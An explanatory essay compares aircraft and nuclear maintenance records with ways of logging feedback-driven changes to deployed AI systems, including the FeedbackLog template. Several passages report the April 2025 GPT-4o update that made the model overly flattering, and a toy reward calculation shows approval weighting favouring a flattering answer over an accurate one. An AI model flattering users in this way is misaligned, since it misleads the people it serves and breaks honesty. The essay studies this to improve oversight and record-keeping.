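# Aircraft and nuclear maintenance records as a model for logging feedback-driven changes to deployed AI systems

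## How aircraft, reactors and deployed AI systems are changed and recorded

An aircraft maintenance record is a file of dated, signed entries describing work done on an aircraft or its parts. Nuclear power plants keep comparable files on their equipment, procedures and safety calculations. In both industries, a regulator approves a machine near the start of its life, and the machine then changes for decades as parts wear out, mechanics replace them and engineers improve the design. The records trace the changes between the machine the regulator approved and the one in use today.

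AI systems also change after release. The company behind a chatbot may rewrite its instructions, retrain it or switch its default settings, often because users complained or pressed a thumbs-down button. A feedback-driven update is a change that a company makes because of what users, experts, regulators or others reported or preferred. Whether aviation and nuclear records are a usable model for logging these updates depends first on what those records do in their own industries.

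### The aircraft and its certificate

A civil aircraft in the United States normally needs an airworthiness certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The usual type, a standard certificate, has no fixed expiry date. Under *§ 21.181 Duration* (eCFR), it stays effective while the aircraft remains on the US register and all maintenance and alterations follow parts 43 and 91 of the aviation rules. Its validity therefore depends on all work done since the aircraft left the factory. The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificate, or set an end date.

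Part 43 requires whoever does the work to make an entry, and the owner or operator must keep the records. In Advisory Circular 43-9D, which replaced a version from June 1998, the FAA (2025) calls adequate records "tangible evidence" that the aircraft meets the requirements and warns that insufficient or nonexistent records may make the certificate invalid. The circular is guidance and is not binding in its own right, and most of it does not apply to airline maintenance programs, which have their own rules. The FAA also explains how an owner can reconstruct lost records, so losing them does not necessarily make the aircraft permanently unusable.

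The maintenance record matters most directly when work ends. Someone with the right authority must then approve the aircraft for return to service, which is the formal permission to use an aircraft or part again after work or inspection. Under eCFR's *§ 43.5 Approval for return to service after maintenance*, nobody may give that approval until the maintenance entry exists, even if the work was done perfectly. If the work changed the operating limits in the flight manual, someone must revise those first as well.

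The entries are evidence that an aircraft is airworthy. The FAA's *Maintenance and Alteration Data* (2002) sets two conditions for this. The aircraft must be in a condition for safe operation, with acceptable levels of problems such as corrosion, tyre wear and leaks. It must also conform to its type certificate, so its configuration and components must match the approved drawings and specifications, plus any approved alterations. Those documents make up the approved design, which is the configuration a regulator has accepted and the standard people judge the machine against. An inspector can check much of the wear by looking, but needs the documents to know whether the aircraft conforms.

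### Maintenance and alteration

Maintenance restores the approved condition, while an alteration changes the design. The federal definition of maintenance, in eCFR, covers inspection, overhaul, repair, preservation and the replacement of parts. Simple upkeep is defined separately as preventive maintenance. *Major/Minor*, by the repair station trade association ARSA, points out that the same list of definitions has no entry for "repair" or "alteration" on their own. ARSA bases the distinction on a different rule, which requires work to return an article to its "original or properly altered condition". A repair restores the original condition, and an alteration creates a properly altered one, which ARSA also calls a "new original".

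Replacing a worn aircraft tyre with another of the same approved type is maintenance, whereas adding computer-generated terrain video to the transparent display in front of a pilot's eyes is an alteration. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Obtaining Approval of Data* (2016, revised June 2026) uses that display as an example of a feature so novel that existing safety standards might not cover it.

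A machine can be restored without being made new. The FAA's 2002 guidance explicitly rejects a factory-new standard, and the FAA's *Engine Repairs* accepts a part in either its original condition or "serviceable condition" under the maintenance instructions. The approved condition is therefore a range, so an aircraft can vary within its tolerances and still conform.

An alteration changes the baseline for everyone who works on the aircraft later. The trade magazine AviationPros defines an alteration as a change to the original design "or properly altered condition", so a second alteration starts from the result of the first. A mechanic who doesn't know about the first may restore the aircraft to the wrong state. US owners could once satisfy the rules with a list of current major alterations. The FAA found that these lists had too little detail to show whether an alteration was still airworthy,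 and the rule now requires a copy of the full form for each one.

### The reactor and its safety analysis

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998) describes how the agency licenses reactors based on a final safety analysis report. The company applying for an operating licence submits this report, which contains a description of the plant, its operating limits, and an analysis of how its safety functions will work in a set of assumed accidents. The NRC grants the licence after finding, among other things, that the builders followed the design and that the plant can run within its limits. From then on, the plant must match the analysis, and the company must update the report periodically to keep it complete and accurate.

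The report is the core of the licence. The wider "licensing basis", according to the definition reproduced on FindLaw, also includes orders, exemptions, licence conditions and commitments the company made in official letters.

The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that 10 CFR 50.59 lets a company change a nuclear plant without asking permission every time, as long as the changes maintain the acceptable levels of safety documented in the plant's safety analysis report. The agency now proposes to loosen that rule in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which is 553 pages long according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). With or without the revision, a reviewer has to compare a proposed change with a written description of the plant, so the comparison depends on the description being accurate.

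This can fail, as it did at Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut. In 1995 the NRC recognised that the plant had been carrying out refuelling shutdowns in a way that fell outside the design basis set out in its own safety report (NRC, 1997). Thompson (1997) relayed the utility's findings on the causes to the commissioners in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*. The utility found that the safety report contained errors and omissions, that staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together, and that the plant's administrative process would not have kept the report accurate even if everyone had followed it precisely.

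That last finding is troubling because the record could become wrong without anyone breaking a procedure. NRC reviewers also found many discrepancies in the licensing documents of a number of other plants, although they still judged the industry's operational safety to be good. The mismatch at Millstone was in how people refuelled the reactor, which would not have appeared in a record that covered only hardware.

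### What changes inside a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system consists of everything that shapes what users get. The model is one part, and the operator can change any part without renaming the product.

| Part | What it does | A change that leaves the name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers in a model that determine its outputs | Further training on new examples |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's text | A new sentence discouraging flattery |
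| Settings | Defaults such as answer length, or whether the system remembers past chats | Memory switched on for new accounts |
| Tools | Search, code execution and other programs the model can call | A different search engine |
| Filters | Separate checks that block or alter what goes in and comes out | A stricter threshold for medical questions |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and handle requests | A faster, less precise way of computing with the same weights |

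Changes to a model's weights under a fixed name are not rare. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model then in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch. Each update involved new training, and often many small adjustments that staff tested independently and then combined. OpenAI conceded that it had not proactively announced the latest update and that its release notes had lacked detail. A user who recorded only "GPT-4o" as the source of an answer would not have identified which version produced it.

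Feedback reaches different parts of a deployed AI system by different routes, and the shortest is an edit to the system prompt. Staff read complaints, agree on what is wrong and add or rewrite a sentence. The software places the new text ahead of each conversation, so behaviour can change with the next reply while the model's weights stay the same. OpenAI edited the prompt as a stopgap in April 2025, after an update had made GPT-4o noticeably too eager to please.

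An operator can change the default value of a setting in response to feedback. For example, if business customers complain that answers are too long, the operator might lower the default length. The effect then depends on the account. Everyone who never changed the setting gets shorter answers, while customers who chose their own value see no difference.

Adding new training data takes longer and changes the model more deeply. Companies do this during post-training, the stage after a model's initial large-scale training, to shape its behaviour. OpenAI describes the first step of post-training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by humans or by existing models. If doctors report that a chatbot handles drug interactions badly, the company can have experts write better answers, add them to the training set and train the model to imitate them. This adjusts the weights the model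 uses for every subject, so it may also change answers unrelated to pharmacology.

The remaining route is a new reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI describes it, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, and rates them on signals such as whether they are correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. It then updates the weights so that higher-rated responses become more likely, and repeats this over many prompts.

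The signals compete, and their relative weighting shapes the result. A toy case with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × user approval

A blunt, correct answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, and a vaguer, flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only accuracy counts, the blunt answer wins by 0.9 to 0.6. If the company weights accuracy and approval equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, even though nobody changed the accuracy scores or decided to reward flattery.

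Some of these routes are easier to trace than others. An engineer can link a sentence in a system prompt to the complaint behind it, but a single thumbs-down that feeds a reward signal is aggregated with other ratings, and no one can tell which part of the model's later behaviour came from it. Feedback can also help determine which version is released, without directly altering any part of the system. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage.

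Aviation's vocabulary fits AI systems only partly, and OpenAI does not draw the analogy itself. Weights do not corrode, so an AI system needs little maintenance to correct wear. Most feedback-driven updates resemble alterations because they change how the system is meant to behave, while others resemble repairs because they correct departures from intended behaviour. Telling the two apart requires an agreed account of the intended behaviour. OpenAI has such an account in its Model Spec, but the company wrote it for itself, whereas a regulator has accepted an aircraft's approved design.

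### Whose feedback counts

Users are the most visible stakeholders and can give feedback most easily, since a rating takes one click. Business customers build products on a model and may notice a change when something in those products stops working. Domain experts such as doctors, lawyers and security researchers can recognise errors that ordinary users would approve. Regulators can require a change. In aviation they do this through airworthiness directives, which operators of affected aircraft must follow.

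AI systems also affect people who never use them, such as a job applicant whose CV an employer ran through a chatbot, or someone about whom a chatbot repeats a falsehood. These people cannot give the system's responses a thumbs-down. The launch process that OpenAI described in May 2025 draws on users, internal experts and, for its most advanced models, outside testers, but it includes no step for hearing from non-users. A log built only from product ratings would omit non-users, and nothing in it would show that they were missing.

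### Discrete, separable, reversible

A common objection to borrowing from aviation is that model updates, unlike hardware changes, are neither discrete nor reversible. For record-keeping, it matters just as much whether changes are separable. A change can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

A change is discrete if someone can date it and describe the system before and after. A prompt edit meets this definition. Training adjusts the weights in many tiny steps, but users normally get only the finished result, on the day the company releases it. A release can also take more than one day, as in April 2025, when an OpenAI rollout began on a Thursday and finished on the Friday.

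Changes are separable if someone can tell their effects apart. This is hard when a company merges many adjustments to an AI system into one update, but hardware changes are not always easy to separate either. The FAA expects engineers evaluating a change to consider the entire aircraft, including other changes that the new one affects. In its 1998 proposal, the NRC worried that several changes, each too small to need its review, could together erode a plant's safety margins.

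A change is reversible if the operator can restore the earlier condition. A company that kept a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, can restore those weights exactly, whereas a mechanic cannot undo the drilling of a hole. Returning to an earlier version is called a rollback. It restores the earlier system only if the company also restores the prompt, settings, tools and filters, and it does not undo what people did based on the answers they got while the newer version was in use.

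## How a complaint becomes a recorded defect

Many entries in a maintenance record begin when someone notices a problem. On an airliner that person is often a pilot, in a nuclear plant it can be any worker, and with a chatbot it may be one of millions of users. The process that follows a report differs greatly among the three.

### The pilot's log entry

eCFR's *Subpart T—Flight Operations* requires the captain of an airliner to make sure that every mechanical irregularity in flight, however minor, is entered in the aircraft's maintenance log by the end of the flight. eCFR's *§ 121.701 Maintenance log* requires anyone who acts on a reported failure that is critical to flight safety to record the action in the same log, and the airline must keep copies within easy reach of the flight crew. Before each flight, the captain must find out the status of every irregularity that the previous crew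 entered.

The airline normally has to fix the fault before the next flight, unless it follows its procedure for deferring repairs. The trade magazine AIN (2010) points out that maintenance can be expensive and a delayed flight inconvenient, which gives people a reason to keep a fault out of the log.

Deferring a repair is a lawful way to relieve some of that pressure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.628 Inoperable instruments and equipment* bars an airliner from taking off with broken equipment unless, among other conditions, it has an approved minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be out of order during a flight and under what conditions. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains that each airline bases its list on a master list for the aircraft type. The airline's list can be stricter but not looser, and the FAA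 must approve it.

An aircraft that will not fly at night may not need a working landing light. Some items on the minimum equipment list come with a procedure, such as having a mechanic lock a valve shut or having the crew plan a different route. Any airworthiness item not on the list must work. The general operating rules in eCFR also exclude certain equipment from these lists, including anything that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safety in all operating conditions.

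The airline must repair a deferred item within three, ten or 120 days, or within an interval specific to that item, depending on its category. The day of discovery does not count, so if a pilot logs a three-day fault at 10 a.m. on January 26, the airline has until the end of January 29 to repair it.

According to the FAA, an approved list also counts as an approved change to the aircraft's design. An aircraft with a properly deferred fault therefore still conforms to its approved design. The regulator accepted that temporary condition before anyone was under pressure to dispatch a particular flight.

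### The condition report

Nuclear plants collect a much wider range of complaints. Criterion XVI of the federal quality-assurance rules for reactors (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) requires a plant to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", which include failures, defective equipment and departures from requirements. If a condition is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, act to prevent a repeat, and report all of this to management. The plant-wide process for meeting these requirements is called the corrective action program.

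The process starts with a condition report. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, defines this as a report of a *potential* condition adverse to quality, so the worker does not have to prove that anything is wrong. Slides from an NRC workshop list typical fields, such as a number, a date, the affected system, a description, what the worker has already done and what they recommend.

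*Follow-up Discussion Regarding Trends in ISFSI Dose Rates* (Chesnutt, 2014), sent to the NRC, includes a procedure from the utility Xcel Energy that describes the next steps in detail. Workers must report even problems they have already fixed, because the plant uses the reports to look for trends. They must tell the shift manager immediately about any safety or equipment concern. A senior reactor operator, who is licensed to direct the plant's operation, then reviews any report of a problem that affects equipment or might require the plant to notify the NRC.

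Screeners then rank the report and decide whether it describes a condition adverse to quality, which department owns it and what that department should do first. At Xcel, severity depends on the problem's actual or potential consequences and how likely it is to recur if nobody acts. The top category covers conditions that could seriously affect safety, such as a threat to the barrier that contains the reactor's cooling water.

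Only a small share of reports get a full investigation. The *Corrective Action Program Benchmarking Report* (2000) gives annual figures for six sites that NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, had picked as good examples. An apparent-cause evaluation is the shorter of the two kinds of analysis.

| Site | Condition reports | Apparent-cause evaluations | Root-cause evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
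| Braidwood | 5,500 | 800 | 55 |
| Calvert Cliffs | 4,000 | 800 | 80 |
| McGuire | 4,800 | 1,600 | 60 |
| Millstone | 7,300 | 3,000 | 100 |
| Palo Verde | 3,000 | 2,600 | 40 |
| San Onofre | 18,000 | 600 | 20 |

At the first five sites, between 1% and 2% of reports led to a root-cause evaluation. San Onofre's total is high because the plant used one reporting process for everything, including matters outside the corrective action program. The number of reports depends heavily on what a site asks people to report, so a high count does not mean a plant is in bad condition.

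Volumes appear to have grown since. A typical US plant may now receive 10,000 or more entries a year, or about 27 a day, on matters ranging from a cracked sidewalk to potentially unsafe operating conditions, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* (2023). Five to ten people typically read each one in the initial review, and the *LWRS Newsletter* (2022), from a US government research program on keeping older reactors running, puts the cost to the industry at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. To reduce this burden, NEI's *Reduce Cumulative Impact from the Corrective Action Program* (2016) advised plants to keep the formal program for the most significant issues and handle lesser ones through other processes.

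At Millstone, the department responsible for a top-level problem had to check about six months after the fix whether it had worked. Before closing a report, someone also explained the outcome in person, where possible, to the worker who had raised the issue. NEI found that most of the six sites gave workers some feedback of this kind because it encouraged them to keep reporting.

Plants also look for patterns across reports, and they can report a trend as a condition in itself. Chesnutt describes how engineers at Xcel's Prairie Island plant review quarterly radiation readings from casks of spent fuel. If the readings are rising, an engineer must open a report, even if no single reading is abnormal. The first task may be to find out why they are rising.

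### Warnings that nobody resolved

A plant can record every symptom of a problem without recognizing the problem. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a cavity in the reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel that holds the fuel. The reactor's cooling water, which contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. At that spot, only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water.

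The plant's records had contained warning signs for years. Staff had seen boric acid on the head during earlier refuelling shutdowns. From 1999, rust-coloured deposits clogged radiation monitor filters, and boric acid kept building up on the air coolers inside the reactor building. Staff wrote condition reports about these problems. But leaks from joints above the head were a familiar problem and seemed to explain the acid, so staff changed the filters and cleaned the coolers without finding out where the rust came from. Managers also repeatedly postponed a modification that would have made the head easier to inspect and clean.

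Unlike the airline system, Davis-Besse had no deadline that forced a decision. An airline must repair a deferred fault by a fixed date or stop flying the aircraft, whereas the modification at Davis-Besse could be postponed from one shutdown to the next. The plant also needed someone to treat an unexplained symptom as a problem in its own right. By 2014, Xcel's procedure had a keyword for an "unexplained condition", with the rust on Davis-Besse's air filters as the example.

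Under the NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), outside inspectors also review each site's records for trends twice a year. They are instructed to consider whether the plant has come to accept a long-standing fault. Signs of this include repeated work orders, decisions to use a faulty part as it is, and looser acceptance criteria. Inspectors also treat a low number of reports from a department as a possible warning, because its threshold for reporting problems may be too high.

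### Work that no complaint started

Much of the work recorded in a maintenance log does not start with a defect report. Mechanics inspect aircraft and replace parts at set intervals whether or not anyone has noticed a fault, and an airworthiness directive can order work on every aircraft of a type, including those that are working properly. Nuclear plants are similar. Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* that US plants have relied on labour-intensive preventive maintenance.

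AI systems also change for reasons other than complaints. A developer may retrain a model on a regular schedule, change a filter because of a new law, or replace its serving software to save money. Requiring a complaint for each logged change would tempt staff to invent one or leave the change out. A template built around stakeholder feedback, such as the 2023 FeedbackLog, can therefore record only part of a system's history.

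### How feedback reaches an AI developer

A developer may feed a thumbs-down into a reward signal or use it to compare two versions of the system. In both cases the rating becomes part of a total, and nobody has the job of finding out what went wrong in the conversation the user rated.

Bug reports work more like a pilot's log entry. A business customer reports that the system has stopped producing valid code, a support engineer tries to reproduce the fault, and someone eventually tells the customer that it is fixed. Several such reports can start a wider investigation, as they did with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Surveys reach some users who never press a feedback button or write to support, but the developer usually sees only the combined results.

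Expert reviewers give fewer but more detailed opinions, often before a release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its test results and trial users' ratings looked good, then withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

Here, as at Davis-Besse, people noticed a symptom they could not fully explain, and the organisation carried on without resolving it. OpenAI did not make this comparison, and the possible consequences were very different. Under a corrective action program, a tester's unease would have been enough to open a report, and someone would have had to answer it. The reviewer could still have trusted the favourable numbers and approved the release, but there would have been a record of who made that decision and why.

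### Pooled ratings

A chatbot can receive far more complaints than a nuclear plant. Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 ratings a day and 2% are negative (these numbers are invented). It would receive 2,000 complaints a day and pass a typical plant's annual total in less than a week. If five people spent one minute each on every complaint, the work would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time jobs. A large developer could afford that. With a hundred times as many ratings, the same review would take about 2,100 people, so the developer would have to rely on sampling or software.

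Developers rarely close individual ratings, both because there are so many and because there may be nothing specific to repair. A broken landing light stays broken until someone replaces it, but a chatbot can give a bad answer once and a good one the next time, because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. Developers can change how often a certain kind of bad answer occurs, but they need many reports or tests to measure that.

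Pooling also hides problems that affect few people. In the same example, the random variation in the daily share of negative ratings is roughly

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.04 percentage points.

Suppose an update doubles the rate of complaints, from 2% to 4%, among a group that gives 1% of all ratings, such as speakers of a less common language. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.02%, which is well within random variation. Within the group, which gives 1,000 ratings a day, random variation is about 0.44 points, so a two-point rise would stand out. The developer would see the problem only if it knew which ratings came from that group and looked at them separately.

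Ranking problems by the number of complaints is also dangerous. Three doctors' reports of a dangerous drug dose matter more than 30,000 complaints about emojis. Nuclear screeners rank reported problems by their consequences and chance of recurrence, and an AI developer could do the same if someone or something reads the complaints as well as counting them.

The difference is therefore large for ratings but much smaller for bug reports and expert reviews, which developers can track individually. Plants also pool some reports to identify trends. The main difference is that each of those reports had an owner, whereas a satisfaction score may combine ratings that nobody examined.

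### Preference or defect

Many complaints about AI are about taste, whereas pilots agree that a radio should work. A lawyer may complain that a response has too few caveats while a programmer complains that the same response has any at all, and both could be describing their needs accurately.

Other industries record suggestions alongside faults. Calvert Cliffs, one of the plants that NEI visited, used the same form for problems and for "potential enhancements". So a log can include preferences. Conflicting preferences are harder to handle, because satisfying one group of users can make the system worse for another. A developer can sometimes avoid the conflict with a setting, so that the lawyer and the programmer each get what they want. But if some users want a chatbot to repeat rumours about a private individual and that individual objects, no setting can satisfy both.

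To call something a defect, people need a standard that it departs from. Under the FAA's guidance on equipment lists, an item is inoperative if it fails to do its job or does not consistently work within its approved limits. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a behaviour specification, in which the developer sets out how its models should behave. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

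A reviewer could use a written specification to sort complaints into defects and requests for alteration. A complaint is a defect, and calls for a repair, if the behaviour departs from the specification. It is a request for alteration if the behaviour follows the specification but people still dislike it. If the specification does not cover the case, someone has to decide what it should say.

Excessive flattery is a good test of this, because OpenAI's Model Spec already told the model not to be sycophantic when the April 2025 update came out. By that standard the flattery was a defect, even though many trial users had liked the new version. Users can like behavior that violates the specification, so a log needs to record user approval separately from compliance.

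A behaviour specification is a weak substitute for an approved aircraft design. Much of it calls for judgment about matters such as how blunt an honest answer should be, so two reviewers could reach different verdicts on the same complaint. It also does not usually state a tolerance, so if a model breaks a rule in one conversation out of 100,000, it is unclear whether the system has a defect or is performing as expected.

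The most serious weakness is that the developer can make a defect disappear by rewriting the rule, even if it has invited public input, as OpenAI has on the Model Spec. The NRC tells its inspectors to look for a similar problem, in which a plant revises its acceptance criteria and a degraded part becomes acceptable. Such a revision can be justified, since the original rule may have been wrong. A log should therefore record which version of the specification the reviewer used and any later change to the relevant rule.

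### Turning complaints into numbered issues

A developer can pool complaints without losing sight of the specific problems they describe. It can group complaints about the same problem, give the group a number, and handle it much as a nuclear plant handles a condition report. For instance, 400 complaints about a chatbot leaving out warnings when it discusses drug interactions might become a single issue with an owner, a severity rank and a link to the rule the chatbot broke.

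The LWRS Program describes MIRACLE, a tool that nuclear researchers built for the grouping step. It sorts the free text of condition reports into more than 100 topics. If a worker describes something like oil near a pump, the tool can file the report under "leakage" even if the worker never used that word. Staff can then track how often each topic comes up. AI developers face a similar task with written complaints.

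Grouping can go wrong. EPRI warns against simple keyword rules. In its example, an operator was late for training on a safety system, and a rule that searched for the system's name would flag this as a safety problem. Language models handle context much better than keyword rules, but someone still has to choose how broad each group is. A new and dangerous mistake about insulin can get lost among harmless slips if "medical errors" is one issue, but if the groups are too narrow, each may look too small to bother with.

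A thumbs-down without a comment is harder to classify. The developer would have to read the conversation, which raises privacy concerns, and might still not learn what the user disliked.

The developer would need a different way to close these issues, because a fault that comes and goes at random has no single moment of repair. It could set a target in advance, such as the warning being missing in fewer than one in 1,000 test questions, and check again some months later, as Millstone did. If it decided to leave a fault in place temporarily, it could restrict the affected use and set a date for the fix, as under a minimum equipment list. Since each complaint would carry its issue number, the developer could tell the people who had complained what it had done.

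## What the written entry must say

A mechanic who has fixed a fault still has to write up the work before anyone may use the aircraft again. eCFR's *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, usually known by its number, § 43.9, requires four items:

- a description of the work, or a reference to technical data that the FAA accepts
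- the date of completion
- the name of the person who did the work, if someone else approved it
- the signature, certificate number and kind of certificate of the person who approved it, if the work was satisfactory

The signature covers only the work in that entry. Major repairs and alterations also need a separate form. Airlines with their own continuous maintenance programs and people who carry out certain inspections record their work under other rules.

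An entry for a small private aircraft might look like this (the details are imaginary):

> 12 March 2026. Removed left main tyre and installed new tyre, part no. 1234-5, serial no. 40718, following the manufacturer's maintenance manual, chapter 32, revision 14. Checked pressure and wheel rotation. Work by L. Brandt. Approved by J. Ortiz, A&P 0000000 [signature].

"A&P" means Ortiz is a mechanic rated for both airframes and engines. The entry does not include the reason Brandt changed the tyre, and § 43.9 does not require it. The tyre may have been worn, punctured or old. On an airliner, the pilot's defect report in the same log often includes the reason, but a private owner's records may list only the work.

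### Enough detail for a stranger

The FAA expects a description detailed enough for "a person unfamiliar with the work" to understand what the mechanic did and by what methods. That person presumably knows aircraft but did not see the work done. For a large job, a full description would fill many pages, so the mechanic can instead cite a document such as a manufacturer's manual, a service bulletin or a work order. The owner must keep a copy of the cited document with the maintenance records unless it is in common use.

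In Business Aviation Insider's *Aircraft Return to Service Statements*, a Gulfstream manager complains that people either leave required information out of maintenance entries or put in so much that the entries are hard to read. He prefers a concise entry that refers to a detailed work order. But a short entry such as "All ADs complied with" is useless because the next mechanic can't tell which airworthiness directives (ADs) applied or how anyone met them. Another maintenance director warns about part numbers, since half of an aircraft wheel can have a different number from the whole assembly.

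AI developers could also shorten their entries by citing the dataset, the configuration file with the weighting of the reward signals, and the code, instead of describing a training run in prose. This works only if the cited files don't change. Aircraft manuals have revision numbers, but a folder of training examples that staff keep editing has none unless someone saves and numbers each version. An entry such as "Retrained on the latest preference data" would have the same flaw as "all ADs complied with" in an aircraft record, because it doesn't identify which version of the data was used.

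Even perfect citations would give the reader less information about an AI system than about an aircraft. A tyre procedure specifies the correct result, including the pressure, as well as the work, but a training configuration describes only the work, and nobody can determine the model's new behaviour from it. The entry therefore also needs test results. A system prompt change is easier to record because the engineer can paste in the old and new sentences, but its effect on behaviour still needs testing.

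### Which records last

Aircraft owners can throw away most entries fairly soon. They must keep the record of a job until someone repeats it, until other work supersedes it, or for one year. (Altimeter and transponder tests are an exception, because they are due only every 24 months.) Six kinds of information last longer, and the seller must hand them over with the aircraft:

- total time in service for the airframe and each engine, propeller and rotor
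- the status of life-limited parts, which owners must retire after a set amount of use
- time since the last overhaul, for items that need one at fixed intervals
- current inspection status
- the status of airworthiness directives, including how the owner complied and when any repeat action is due
- the forms for major alterations

The records that owners must keep describe the aircraft as it is now, while the entries they may discard describe past jobs. The FAA is strictest about life-limited parts and airworthiness directives. If old records for a propeller don't exist, the owner may count its time in service from the last complete overhaul, but for a life-limited part, the FAA accepts only the actual record since the part was new.

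The one-year rule makes sense because new work on an aircraft usually replaces old work. Once a mechanic has fitted a new tyre, the old one no longer affects the aircraft. A rewritten system prompt replaces the old one in much the same way. But if the developer trains each version of a model's weights from the one before, behaviour learned in an early update can survive several later ones. The developer would then need to keep the record of every training update for as long as any model descended from it is in use, which is closer to the rule for life-limited parts.

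Training a new model from scratch is more like rebuilding an engine. When a manufacturer rebuilds an engine to strict standards, it may reset the engine's hours to zero, and the owner may start a new record. But a new model often learns from old training data or an old reward signal, and the developer should keep the histories of those. Similarly, owners who want to move modules between aircraft engines must keep a record for each module, which stays with it. An AI developer that uses one filter in several products could keep a record for that filter in the same way.

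### The FeedbackLog

A § 43.9 entry has no place to record who complained or which fixes were rejected. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) presents a template for machine-learning systems that records both. A team can add the template to any documents it already keeps and start using it at any point in a system's life.

The log opens with a starting point, which describes the data, the model and the metrics before the team consults anyone. One or more records follow, each with four parts:

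- Elicitation: whom the team consulted, why, and what it showed them
- Feedback: what those people answered
- Incorporation: a table of possible updates, showing which update, where and when in the development process, why the team chose it, and its effect on the metrics
- Summary: which updates the team made and what they achieved

A final summary describes the data, model and metrics again, so readers can compare the end with the beginning.

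The elicitation part is useful because the way a team asks for feedback can shape the answer. If a developer showed doctors only its chatbot's best conversations, a later reader ought to know that before trusting their approval. The updates can be changes to the training data, the model or its objective, but also to the interface, the instructions for use or the monitoring arrangements. Barker and colleagues note that prompts belong in the log even though they are neither data nor parameters. They also want teams to justify in writing any decision to do nothing.

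One of their examples comes from a national healthcare body that was developing a WhatsApp chatbot for asthma patients. At the starting point, the team had patient data and a chatbot that combined scripted options with a model's scores, but no statistical metric. It asked a clinician to act out a consultation and received a list of questions that typically come up. The log then compares two ways of using the list:

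| Which | Where | When | Why | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the details part of the metrics | Ecosystem and metrics | After training | Keeps the model flexible | Model can provide the details |
| Build a dataset and fine-tune the model | Dataset | During training | Gives the model new information | Unstable training |

The team chose the first option. In a second record, a clinician listed what they would tell or ask patients if appointments were longer, and the team added this basic information to the dataset.

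The rejected option may be the most useful line in the log, because a new engineer who suggests fine-tuning on the clinician's questions a year later can find out that the team had trouble with it before. But the "why" column explains only why fine-tuning was attractive, so the reader has to infer why the team rejected it. The second record also gives no figure to support its claim that the model now "reliably provides complete answers".

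Practitioners supplied two other logs. A streaming service had been counting a recommendation as a success even if the viewer gave up halfway, so it added "like" buttons and reported more clicks and more watching. A sexual-health service added an "I don't know" answer to its questionnaire because some patients might misread a question or not know the answer, but it had not yet measured the effect. None of the three logs quantifies the effect of a change, and none has a final summary, because all three projects were unfinished. The practitioners also kept to general points to protect company secrets. The only complete log in the paper is the researchers' own, for a hypothetical image-recognition system. The examples are good evidence that the template can hold many kinds of feedback, but weak evidence that a busy team would keep filling it in for years.

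Barker and colleagues also interviewed a user-experience researcher, a developer and an engineering manager, all found through their own networks. All three expected one person to own the log for each system. One said that technical staff had lost track of which versions they were comparing in trials, and why those versions existed, because the product team used different software. A single log might have helped the staff keep track of the versions.

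The interviews also raised the question of who may read or change a log, and the researchers suggest letting most employees read it and few edit it. Two practitioners worried about organising the entries, since a large company would have many logs with different owners, and one decision may depend on several of them. Two thought chasing colleagues for their contributions could be a nuisance for the owner. They still expected future audits to require detailed logs like these.

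In aviation, the mechanic who did the work writes a short entry and cites the manual for the rest, which reduces the labour of record-keeping. A log owner at an AI company could similarly link to test reports and records of code changes. Recording the reasons for a change would still take effort, because they often haven't been written down anywhere.

### Ten fields

Putting the aviation rule and the FeedbackLog side by side gives ten fields:

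| Field | § 43.9 entry | FeedbackLog |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Yes, described or cited | Yes |
| Date | Yes | No, only the stage of development |
| Who did the work | Yes | No |
| Who approved it | Yes, with a signature and certificate number | No |
| Who gave feedback, and how | No | Yes |
| What they wanted or reported | No | Yes |
| Options considered, including rejected ones | No | Yes |
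| Reason for the choice | No | Yes |
| Measured effect | No | Yes |
| State of the system before and after | No | Yes |

The aviation entry has four fields and the FeedbackLog has seven, but they share only one. The FeedbackLog has no field for the date. Its "when" column lists stages such as "training", so a user who got a strange answer on 3 May could not tell from the template alone whether an update came before or after. The log also has no certifying signature, and although the interviewees expected each log to have an owner, the template has no field for that person's name.

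A mechanic can leave the reasoning out of an entry because engineers have usually done it already. They chose the tyre and wrote the procedure, which leaves the mechanic few options. An AI team responding to complaints about flattery has no such procedure and may choose between a new prompt, new training data and a different reward signal. If the entry doesn't explain that choice, there may be no other document that does.

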